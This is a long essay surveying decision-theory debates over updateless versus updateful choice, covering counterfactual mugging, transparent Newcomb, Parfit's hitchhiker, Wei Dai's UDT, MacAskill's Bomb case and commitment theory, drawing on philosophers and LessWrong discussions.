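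Hedden's view doesn't by itself rule out updatelessness, though. He thinks there is a uniquely rational prior, and that your beliefs at any moment should be that prior conditioned on all your present evidence. Because this prior doesn't belong to any earlier self, an updateless agent could use it now to choose the best policy, whatever the agent used to believe. The case against updatelessness therefore needs a further premise, that an agent should judge its choice by the probabilities it has after conditioning.

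### What an earlier self can't settle by intending

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on decision theory, supplies that premise in his essay *Against dynamic consistency*. If rationality is about "winning", he sees no independent reason to measure winning from any perspective but the agent's own. He defends this by answering a series of objections about transparent Newcomb, where an earlier self thinks about the problem and a later self sees the boxes.

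One objection is that the earlier self can decide that the later one will take one box. This has wide appeal. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists. Many argued in terms of committing to one box, and agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self who can bind the later one should do so. But an intention doesn't bind anyone. It doesn't create an obligation either, just as declaring your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. You might answer that your later self will one-box because they will recognise that it is rational, but the two sides disagree about whether it is.

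A critic might object that this makes all action mysterious, since there is always a gap between forming an intention and carrying it out. DiGiovanni replies that almost always, either you learn nothing relevant during the gap, or the intention already determines what you do and leaves nothing to decide. In transparent Newcomb, however, the later self has both new information and a decision to make.

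People influence their future selves every day. If you work up the willpower to go to the gym, by the time you arrive it feels easier to exercise than to go home. If you promise to keep a secret, your conscience will probably make you not want to tell it. In both cases, the later self has its own reasons to follow through. By contrast, DiGiovanni struggles to imagine psyching himself up to one-box, seeing both boxes open in front of him, and then feeling worse about taking both than about taking one. This claim about human psychology may not hold for a program whose code someone can edit, but such a program can bind itself, so on this view it should do so.

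The later self also shares the earlier one's values and would like them both to have the million. DiGiovanni agrees, but says the later self can't make the million more likely, because it is already certain what the box contains. He says that if the earlier self was unable to bind itself, it shouldn't blame the later self for that.

The strongest updateless reply is that the later self is choosing a policy, and one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that one-boxing makes the most money only according to a prior that is still uncertain about the boxes, and that ranking policies by that prior already assumes updatelessness. This seems right, but an updateless theorist could object that his own premise, that only the later self's probabilities count, already assumes updatelessness is false.

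DiGiovanni concedes that it might be good, from the earlier self's point of view, for the later self to *believe* that updatelessness is rational. Time-slice rationality is a standard for judging decisions, and you may sometimes do better by that standard if you don't believe in it. He worries that people will carry the belief into cases where this justification no longer applies.

One such case is anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to infer from your own existence or location. Suppose Sleeping Beauty can buy a ticket at each waking that costs $7 and pays $10 on tails. If she is a thirder, who gives tails a 2/3 chance when she wakes, and follows EDT, she treats buying now as evidence that she buys at every waking. She therefore expects to gain $6 on tails and lose $7 on heads, so buying looks worth about $1.67. If on Sunday she also took a bet that won her $6.50 on heads and lost her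 $6.40 on tails, she loses 50 cents overall on heads and 40 cents on tails. You could use this sure loss to argue that she has the wrong beliefs. But if the coin instead determined whether one person or two would ever exist, nobody was around beforehand to take the first bet, or to want to bind anyone. DiGiovanni complains that people still appeal to sure losses and updatelessness in cases like this.

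He has a similar complaint about logical updatelessness, since there was never an earlier version of him who didn't yet know whether he would exist. He also suspects that people overestimate how much their intentions achieve. Someone who pays Omega because of a "commitment" they could have broken may lose the money without getting the benefit of being committed, because a good predictor would have seen that they might not pay.

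A commenter in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, thought DiGiovanni had conceded too much. The commenter argued that it isn't good for you if someone becomes confused and starts serving your interests, because you can care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. If so, even the earlier self might not want the later one to hold a useful but mistaken belief.

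None of this determines which sense of "if" an agent should use when it considers what would happen if it chose each option. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay pointed out that an agent could combine time-slice rationality with FDT. Such an agent would make the same choices as MacDermott and colleagues' updateful FDT.

### Binding from now on

On this view, the best choice depends on when the agent decides. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency* gives the simplest version of the advice, which is to take both boxes in the moment but to commit beforehand to taking one if you can. The precommitment point is the moment the agent binds itself, and the agent takes into account everything it knows at that moment.

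Suppose an agent first becomes able to bind itself on Monday, and it faces three counterfactual muggings. In the first, Omega told it on Sunday that the coin had landed tails. In the second, Omega scanned the agent and tossed the coin on Sunday but hasn't announced the result. In the third, Omega will scan the agent and toss the coin on Tuesday. On Monday, a commitment to pay is worth −$100 in the first case and $4,950 in the third, so the agent refuses to pay in the first and binds itself to pay in the third. In the second case, an EDT agent binds itself to pay, but a CDT agent doesn't, because the scan has already happened. An updateless agent whose standpoint lies before Sunday pays in all three.

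The binding has to be real, as DiGiovanni stressed in a discussion that was still going on in July 2026. The discussion was about the philosopher Adam Elga's argument concerning people who give a proposition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In Elga's example, Sally has a very wide range for rain and is offered two bets on it, one after the other. She would be better off accepting both than refusing both, whatever the weather, but her beliefs allow her to refuse each one.

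Elga says that planning to accept the second bet can't help Sally if she refuses the first. She cares only about money, and the second bet has the same consequences whether she planned to accept it or had never heard of the first. She therefore has no more reason to obey a rule against breaking plans than a rule against breaking mirrors. DiGiovanni makes a similar argument about intentions and doesn't defend plans. He instead proposes a binding commitment, which would leave Sally no choice to make about the second bet.

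Another participant then posted an objection written by Claude, Anthropic's language model: if Sally has to bind herself against something her own beliefs permit, something is wrong with those beliefs. DiGiovanni answered that Elga's argument shows only that she should commit to avoiding sure losses, not that she should have precise probabilities. You could raise the same objection against updateful choice in general, because an updateful agent keeps needing to bind itself where an updateless agent does not. Binding itself may take a lot of resources, and an agent that meets a predictor without warning has no time to do it.

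### Why not simply pay?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this objection with Parfit's hitchhiker. If he were stranded in the desert, he would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay his rescuer. But he asks why he should go to that trouble when he could just pay. He might have no bomb, or not know how to build one, and he doesn't see why his survival should depend on that. He would rather learn to make and keep commitments, a skill he could use anywhere.

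DiGiovanni responds with a different scene in the city, in which you are the traveller. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5, and nothing bad will happen if she refuses. On the time-slice view, you have no more reason to pay the driver than your mother has to burn the money, because you are already alive, which is what you both want.

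However, the comparison leaves out that the driver's decision to rescue you depended on a prediction about *you*, not your mother. If he had picked you up only because he predicted that she would burn the money, she would be in the same position as your later self, and at least some people would probably feel that she should burn it. Someone who thinks that selves are like other people can still say she has no reason to. But the original scene is persuasive partly because the driver made no prediction about her.

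In the thread on Elga's argument, one participant took the updateful view that only the consequences from now on matter, however he got here. Another pointed out that he would therefore refuse to pay in the city, so the driver would leave him behind. He accepted this, but called it a problem for him, not for his theory. The other participant then imagined a driver who needs to be only 80% sure of getting paid, so that the traveller could improve his chances by coming to care more about promises. The first participant saw no difficulty there either, and said that if he wanted to survive, he should constrain himself as much as possible.

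Causal theorists don't think the survival of payers shows that paying is rational, just as they don't think the wealth of one-boxers shows that one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reasons the same way about the twin prisoner's dilemma. He thinks rational twins defect, even though both would do better by cooperating.

Carlsmith gives a harder case for people who take one box only while it is closed. Your long-dead great-grandfather, a good predictor, left the two boxes in your attic. You bring the opaque box downstairs, open it and find the million. The other box, with $1,000 inside, is still in the attic, and you are free to go back for it. An updateful EDT agent would. If your great-grandfather counted that as taking both boxes, an agent that foresees the second trip can't expect to find the million. So even in the ordinary Newcomb problem,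 an EDT agent may have to bind itself before it opens the box, unless the rules make its first choice final.

Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining dispute is about words. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays, and that you should commit to paying if you can, but they disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees in the interview *Christiano decision theory excerpt* that the issue is largely semantic when it comes to updatelessness. That seems right for agents that can bind themselves in time. But the dispute isn't only about words when an agent hears about the coin before it has had any chance to commit, because whether it should hand over $100 then depends on which theory it follows.

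### Caring about the people you might have been

Christiano has also suggested that many of these puzzles are about what an agent wants rather than how it should make decisions. He imagines a creature whose goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy. The creature isn't irrational when it neglects art on Tuesday, but on Monday it would like to prevent the change and has reason to plan accordingly.

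He thinks people are a bit like this. Suppose that at 7 a.m. there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. At 7, he doesn't mind whether the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who hears silence stubs his toe. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the Paul who heard silence. To test whether only his beliefs have changed, he imagines that someone duplicates him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Before the copying, he knows that both Pauls will exist and cares about both. Once he has heard the bell, he cares mostly about himself. He finds it hard to describe this as anything but a change in preferences.

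In his version of transparent Newcomb, the big box holds $10,000 only if the predictor expects you to leave the small box whether you see the big one full or empty. When you find the big box empty, you stop caring about the versions of you who would have found it full, and you take the $1,000 in the small box. Before you walked in, you would have wanted to prevent this change in what you care about, either by making a commitment or, if you were an EDT agent, by keeping your eyes shut.

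Altruists may not have this problem. If you want money only to do good with it, you will give up $1 so that your copy in another city gets $2, even after you know which copy you are. It is less clear whether you should go on caring about people in a world that didn't happen. Christiano thinks a mind could be rational either way. He was tentatively comfortable using UDT, and no longer found updating very plausible as a fundamental principle. But he also didn't think that wanting to be stable on reflection was much of an argument for one-boxing in transparent Newcomb.

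A commenter asked Christiano whether he would modify himself, if he could, so that his future copies kept caring about each other. He said that he probably would, but that he didn't particularly want to undo earlier changes to his values. Christiano therefore puts the precommitment point in the present, as DiGiovanni does, though he reaches this position by thinking about preferences. He added that if your values were about to turn into either A or B at random, it would be worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of the two.

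Christiano's reason was that your present values are a fair compromise between the people you might become, so keeping them lets those people make trades that benefit everyone. Lukas Finnveden disagreed, and thought that such mutual trades were only a small fraction of what you gain by keeping your values fixed. For example, if each of two copies can give up $1 so that the other gets $2, and both do it, each ends up $1 ahead. Similar copies who follow EDT can manage this without freezing their values, because each one's generosity is evidence of the other's.

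He thought the other gains came from changing which of your future selves are likely to exist, and from imposing one-way transfers between them. In transparent Newcomb, leaving the small box when the big one is empty makes a version of you who sees a full box more likely to exist, but doesn't make that version's life better. The counterfactual mugging is a one-way transfer from the version who sees tails to the version who sees heads. Your present self decides how to weigh one version's gain against another's loss, and some versions will predictably end up worse off. Finnveden still thought that keeping your values fixed was good overall. Another commenter was less comfortable, and said that if we really regard our future selves as distinct agents, locking in their values looks a lot like brainwashing.

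Abram Demski also starts from shared purposes, but he uses them to argue against treating the selves as separate agents. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he describes an agent as a web of parts that serve common purposes, the way a heart pumps blood or a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Such parts don't generally fight each other, so he thinks good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other either. This challenges Hedden, who is willing to leave two selves in a prisoner's dilemma. But Demski leaves room for an agent to refuse Omega. It might care only about what happens in the real world, and treat the coin flip as evidence of which world that is. He also admits that UDT has a drawback. CDT and EDT require only the agent's present state of mind and the acts open to it, whereas UDT also requires a prior, and someone has to decide what that prior should already include.

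## The view that an agent should follow the policy an earlier standpoint would choose

An agent that commits itself only from now on gives no weight to a bet it has already lost. Updateless theorists think it should give that bet weight, even if it never had a chance to commit to anything. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective of the present, a requirement the updateless view drops.

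Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, from March 2009, isolates the issue by ruling out any real commitment. If you had known about Omega's game in advance, he wrote, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you kept the $100. But you hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so only your own reasoning can make you pay. One commenter thought that reasoning was enough, arguing that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X."

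Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned this attitude into a procedure five months later. He took the position of someone writing an AI and asked what its source code S should be. The AI receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y.

In Dai's design, the programmer gives S a list of programs that might describe the universe and a utility function over the ways they could run. S finds every place where one of these programs calls S with input X. For each possible output, it estimates how the programs would run if S returned that output in all those places, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai admitted that the design still lacked a "mathematical intuition" for estimating consequences S can't prove, and a way to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

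Dai wrote the mugging as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped, so that Omega asks for money on heads. The AI starts with $100. If S pays on the input "heads", the AI ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it has $100 either way. The tails branch still counts after S receives the input "heads", because in that branch Omega works out what S would do on that input.

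Such an agent can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answer. The best output after any sequence of draws is the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. The AI can find this without updating, by choosing the response to each sequence that scores best across all the orders in which the balls might come out.

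### From the best act to the best policy

People now call this version UDT 1.0. It picks the best output for the input it has received, and in February 2010 Dai found a case where that fails. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Suppose copy 1 runs UDT 1.0 and thinks that if it chooses A, copy 2 will too. By symmetry, if it chooses B, copy 2 will also choose B, so both options are worth nothing. Suppose instead it thinks that if it chooses A, copy 2 will choose B. Then A and B are both worth $10, and it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

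UDT 1.1 puts the input aside and compares complete policies:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie for best. Because both copies run the same procedure, they break the tie the same way. If they settle on the third row, copy 1 looks up its own number and chooses A, and copy 2 chooses B.

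McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the general formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a way the world might go, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, before it considers any input. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). As long as it remembers f*, it never has to calculate expected utility again.

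One commenter objected that UDT 1.0 doesn't have to fail here, because a programmer could give each copy the right beliefs about what the other would do. Another called that cheating, since the programmer would have to work out the answer first and then write it into the beliefs.

### Arguments for going back

An updateful agent that expects to meet predictors would, if it could, replace its decision procedure with one that pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and leaves the small box in Newcomb's problem. Abram Demski made this point in comments on a draft of MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He argued that CDT and EDT agents, by their own standards, would both choose FDT for many later problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. That stability is attractive to anyone building a system that might be able to change its own code.

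However, an agent that rewrites itself on Monday still has no reason to become one that pays up over a coin flip it already knows landed tails on Sunday. The argument therefore supports binding from Monday on, and it covers earlier events only if you already think the earlier prior should decide. One early participant in the discussion called UDT's stability rather vacuous, because the theory achieves it more or less by definition.

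In a related argument, Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never assign negative value to information, whereas other agents sometimes do. Suppose an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem can look inside the opaque box for free, and the 99% accurate predictor foresees whether it will look. Once it has looked, it takes both boxes whatever it sees. It therefore expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. An updateless agent can look, because it will stick to its policy anyway.

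This argument is less circular than it may seem, because the EDT agent itself would rather not know. But an updateful theorist can accept that preference. The agent loses money by having the information only because the predictor reacts to what the agent would do with it, and the agent can decline to look or bind itself beforehand. Once it has looked and seen a million dollars, it doesn't regret looking. The argument shows that being updateful can cost an agent money, which most defenders of updatefulness already accept.

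The most direct argument is that an updateless policy has the highest expected value according to the prior. Demski thinks this clarifies the sense in which UDT "gets the most utility". In a game with one player and some chance moves, UDT chooses the best overall strategy. Standard game theory also requires the strategy to be best from every point the player might reach, but UDT drops this requirement, called subgame optimality.

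MacAskill doubts that the prior is a sensible standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after trying both you found that you prefer hummus. He says the prior favours avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy according to the prior is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like, which is now hummus. That seems right, and it is the same point as in the urn example. But "best according to the prior" is circular as an argument for updatelessness, because an updateful agent can equally say that its choice is best according to its present probabilities. Demski wrote that he mainly wanted to show that there is a coherent sense in which FDT is optimal, whether or not one agrees with it.

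One commenter tried to avoid the circularity with a symmetric mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who don't care about their counterfactual selves get nothing, he argued, while those who do always gain $9,900, so you don't need a prior to see which is better. But an updateful EDT agent would probably pay too. When it sees heads, paying is good evidence that it would also have paid on tails, and therefore that it will receive the $10,000. The case is therefore a problem for updateful CDT more than for updating in general.

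The LessWrong page on *Counterfactual Mugging* calls updatelessness "all-upside" in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, because the agent gets a better result in the situation it is actually in. The ordinary mugging is "mixed-upside", because the benefit goes to another possible self. How well updateless agents do is a fairly persuasive argument for updatelessness in the all-upside cases. In the mugging, however, the agent who pays has done badly, and you can say it chose well only if you think the prior matters for its own sake.

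### Resolute, cohesive and policy-based choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen had already defended "resolute choice", the view that it is rational to carry out a plan you adopted even when doing so now leaves you worse off. A resolute hitchhiker who planned to pay the driver will pay him. But resolute choice applies only if you actually adopted a plan, so it gives no guidance when Omega presents you with a problem you hadn't anticipated.

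Meacham's cohesive decision theory doesn't require an actual earlier commitment. It tells you to do what you *would* have bound yourself to do, so it can recommend paying Omega even if you had never thought about coins before. It is very close to UDT here. The theory leaves open how to interpret conditionals, and a causal interpretation can still limit how far back it applies, as in Meacham's case of a prediction made before the agent was born.

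Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, applies causal decision theory (CDT) to policies. Barnett thinks that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, as in CDT, but that CDT is wrong to ignore predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent would act. In policy-based CDT, the agent therefore chooses a policy and doesn't condition on observations it makes during its lifetime. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive, but argues that it is necessary to account for predictors and becomes an advantage when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

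Barnett also has to say what a policy is and when it begins to exist. The timing is crucial for a causal theory because a policy can affect only predictions made after that point, the same limit as in MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT. Two people who both accept policy-based CDT could still disagree about whether to pay Omega if one places the policy before Omega's scan and the other places it after.

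### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's Bomb case shows how much an updateless agent may have to give up. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict you again.

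CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left even though it expects to burn. He considers this worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

The recommendation comes from comparing the expected losses of two policies. Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. If your policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves Left empty, so your expected loss is D divided by a trillion trillion. If your policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb, there is almost always a bomb in Left, and you lose about $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless D is above $100 trillion trillion. Someone who thinks no sum of money could compare with burning to death would take Right even from the earlier standpoint.

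Demski didn't find the recommendation bizarre. He compared MacAskill to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He also proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to face it. Bomb's description includes an error rate, so other outcomes were possible, and he thinks we should judge the agent's choice across all of them. MacAskill could reply that the gambler has already lost, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it.

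Another commenter pointed out that the case also depends on what the simulated you saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would take Left, so if you now see a bomb there, the predictor must have made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. An updateless agent can then take Right without paradox, because its response to a bomb played no part in the prediction.

Suppose instead that the simulation saw a bomb. Then you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you care only about yourself, you might reason that a simulation ends as soon as it chooses, so its choice can't hurt it, while the real you would burn, and so you would take Right. UDT can't represent this sort of selfishness, because its utility function covers whole histories of the world and doesn't mark which person in them is you. The commenter thought this was fine for an AI, which needn't have selfish values, but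 a problem for a theory meant for people.

In practice, you would be far more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have met her one mistake. Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million. Then Left is the better policy only if, before the case arises, your probability of meeting a bomb given that you take Left is below one in 100,000. You might well reasonably put the risk of a faulty predictor or a false note above that.

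### Doing well and choosing well

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he objects to FDT's verdict in a milder case. Someone will reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay them $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you know this will never happen again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." But he admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

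He is more interested in the claim that FDT agents do better, which he thinks depends on how you measure success. Of two people being blackmailed, the one who pays does far better, but over a whole life, someone who would refuse may do better because they are rarely blackmailed. Even that advantage depends on the environment, because someone might set out to punish FDT agents.

A commenter replied that if the blackmailer were infallible, nobody who would refuse could be in this situation, and that if she is fallible, the cases in which FDT does worse are less likely than the ones in which it does better. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a fairer test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. This is the original disagreement again, because his test leaves out the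 branches that an updateless theorist wants to include.

Another defender argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of you in someone else's prediction, and that refusing might make this so. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz would get the advantages of refusal by changing what the agent wants. Refusing is rational even under CDT if you are proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. Cooperating with your twin in a prisoner's dilemma is also rational under CDT if you care as much about your twin's prison sentence as about your own. He thinks an agent designed for our world should be a CDT agent who cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says such situations practically never arise.

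Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that everyone can agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that it depends on what you know. Suppose she is going to face boxes that a long-dead predictor filled. You should hope that she follows EDT or FDT if you don't know what is in the boxes, but CDT if you can see what is in them and she can't. So even someone who wants only the best for the agent has to choose a standpoint.

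### Commitment theory

In July 2026, a LessWrong writer proposed a truce in which decision theory would study which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would study how to make your future self act irrationally when that is useful. The writer invites readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who keeps this commitment behaves like an FDT agent. In Bomb, loyalty to their past self leads them to take Left and burn, but they don't have to claim that this is the rational choice.

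This removes much of what critics find absurd. It also fits MacAskill's complaint that FDT isn't "playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which judge individual acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to judge ways of making decisions. MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, applies CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so defecting can be the right act even though the right disposition is to cooperate. The LessWrong writer objects that this can't justify paying Omega in a mugging you didn't foresee, because once you know the coin fell tails, no disposition you assess now can benefit from heads.

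But the same problem affects the great commitment. The writer says that making it is tautologically good, but that isn't true for an agent that judges from the moment it commits. Such an agent would leave out any coin it already knows fell tails, so its commitment would have a starting date. The writer thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail to tell the difference. That is plausible, but showing that the backward-looking part is harmless doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt it.

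Another question, raised by DiGiovanni, is whether a resolution binds anyone. The writer compares the great commitment to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which often works. The writer says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep that commitment while looking at a bomb.

### How far back?

An early enough standpoint may leave out facts you can't seriously doubt, such as your own existence. In Schwarz's Procreation case, you know that having children would make you miserable, though you would rather be miserable than never have lived. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends having children, which makes you miserable.

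A commenter replied that your father's reasoning depends on his father's, and so on back to someone who had no such reason to have children, so the story is impossible if every generation must follow FDT. Schwarz answered that he had meant only that your father probably chose as you do, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The odd advice disappears if the agent may take its own existence as known, which a partly updateless theory could allow.

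Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has a more basic worry. He considers an agent that goes back to an earlier state of information, briefly searches for the policy that best serves its utility function from that standpoint, and then applies that policy to what it now knows. At the earlier standpoint, the agent has less information and less time to think, yet somehow has its present values. If the standpoint is so early that you don't know who or where you are, Ngo asks, "how are you meant to know what you care about?"

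If the policy depends on whatever values the agent turns out to have, the earlier standpoint has to weigh the satisfaction of one possible set of values against another, and Ngo points out that there is no canonical way to do this. He eventually suggested that the agent should also go back to its earlier preferences, including those about how its values should change. This would make UDT look more like an ethical theory.

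Someone replied that an agent can treat its values as one more observation. It wants to maximise "whatever I turn out to care about", and it learns what that is. Ngo's example of what this implies has two possible worlds. In one, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in the other it is the reverse. You are in the world where lollipops are easy, and you turn out to want paperclips. A lollipop-maker tells you that it had committed to giving you everything it owned in the other world if you would do the same for it in this one. Under UDT, you should hand over everything you own. Ngo was willing to accept that, but said it would be nuts to do the same for a creature that wanted to maximise pain.

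Another participant defended UDT as originally developed, which assumed that an agent's preferences never change and are separate from its knowledge. On that assumption, if an agent's values have drifted, its present utility function is a mistake and it should follow the earlier one. This answers Ngo only for agents whose values were complete from the start. People mostly discover what they care about by learning about the world, so for them the assumption excludes most of the problem by definition.

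It is also unclear which prior an agent should go back to if, like a person, it didn't start out with a probability for Omega's coin toss. You could use the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would have with no evidence at all, as Hedden's view would allow, but then you need some reason to think there is only one such prior. For a program, the creator's prior is at least a natural candidate. A comment on Dai's 2009 post suggests that an AI should return, for each input, the output its creator would have chosen given enough time and computing power to write a giant lookup table. Such an AI would pay Omega because paying would have maximised the creator's expected utility when the code was written.

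### Dai's later doubts

By 2023, Dai no longer thought the theory was clearly progress. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". There had been one big open problem, Newcomb's, and now there were many. He suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of work as a set of new puzzles.

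One of them is the selfishness that came up in Bomb. If you care more about whoever is "me", your goals will conflict with those of your copies, and you will want to change yourself. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that agents have no such values, which is why Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks.

The argument that updateful agents would want to become updateless may not hold in a mixed population. Suppose 90% of agents are UDT agents and 10% are CDT agents, nobody can tell which is which, and they meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once. With the same payoffs as in the twin dilemma, UDT agents who cooperate average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the CDT agents, who defect, average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so a CDT agent in this population would not want to become a UDT agent.

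Some commenters thought this wasn't a serious problem. One compared it to any situation where you can cheat without getting caught, and another said the UDT agents do worse because, in effect, each of them is looking after a larger group. Dai pointed out that if CDT agents were the majority instead, they would still defect, and a UDT minority would gain nothing.

Another researcher argued in the comments that later work on learning agents has largely supported the intuition behind UDT, though not any of the old formal versions. The researcher also thought the choice of prior is subjective. Each prior does well in the worlds to which it gives high probability, and none does best in all of them. Dai said he would find that pretty unsatisfying. He said UDT had looked better in the early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open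 for so long. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by the time he wrote the post.

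## The view that an agent should leave out some information and use the rest

An updateful agent stops caring about the heads branch once it knows that the coin landed tails, while a fully updateless agent keeps caring about it. Several people who developed updateless decision theory have since looked for a position between the two.

The simplest compromise is to care about the other branch, but less. Suppose an agent that has heard "tails" counts a dollar in the heads branch as worth w dollars in its own. It will pay Omega $100 for a prize of $X on heads only if wX is more than 100. If w is 0.5, the prize must be above $200, so the agent pays when the prize is Nesov's $10,000 and refuses when it is $101. An agent with w = 1 pays in both cases, and one with w = 0 pays in neither. Any w above 0.01 is enough for Nesov's prize.

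The commenter who suggested the $101 case wanted to allow for selfishness. An agent might care about other people in an updateless way, while its concern for itself shifts to whichever self it turns out to be. But an agent with w = 0.5 still disagrees with its earlier self over small prizes. Before the toss, it cares equally about both branches, so the $101 offer is worth 50 cents to it and it wants to bind itself to pay. After hearing "tails", it refuses.

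An agent can also be partly updateless by ignoring some facts and using others. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, points out that partly updateless theories can't all be ranked from least to most updateless. For example, an agent that ignores coin tosses but uses everything it knows about arithmetic is neither more nor less updateless than one that does the reverse.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

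In Nesov's arithmetical version of the mugging, Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would hand over $100 on hearing "even". An agent that can't work out the digit gives odd and even about equal chances, so paying looks worth $4,950, just as it did with the coin.

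Since the digit couldn't have been different, it is unclear how Omega could predict the agent's reply to "even" when the digit is odd. Omega might run the agent's program and tell it that the digit is even. The agent could then do well in either case by working out the digit itself and paying only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent recognizes that the statement is false and pays, so the real agent collects $10,000. One early commenter saw no reason not to use this strategy.

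Nesov's Omega blocks the trick by altering the program it simulates so that the part calculating the digit also returns "even". It is hard to say how much Omega would have to alter. A researcher who later analysed the problem noted that a capable reasoner can calculate digits of pi in many ways, some well disguised, and Omega might miss a few. Two agents that would make the same choices could then get different rewards because they calculate the digit differently. Another commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if the question were about the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and argued that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even.

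Another version needs no tampering. At first nobody has the computing power to learn anything about whether a certain digit is odd or even, and later everybody does. At the start, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If the digit is odd, the agent may pay $1 or refuse. At the start, the expected gain is 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 for an agent that is sure to pay and $0 for one that is sure to refuse. So the problem doesn't depend on impossible worlds, only on there being a time when nobody could do the calculation.

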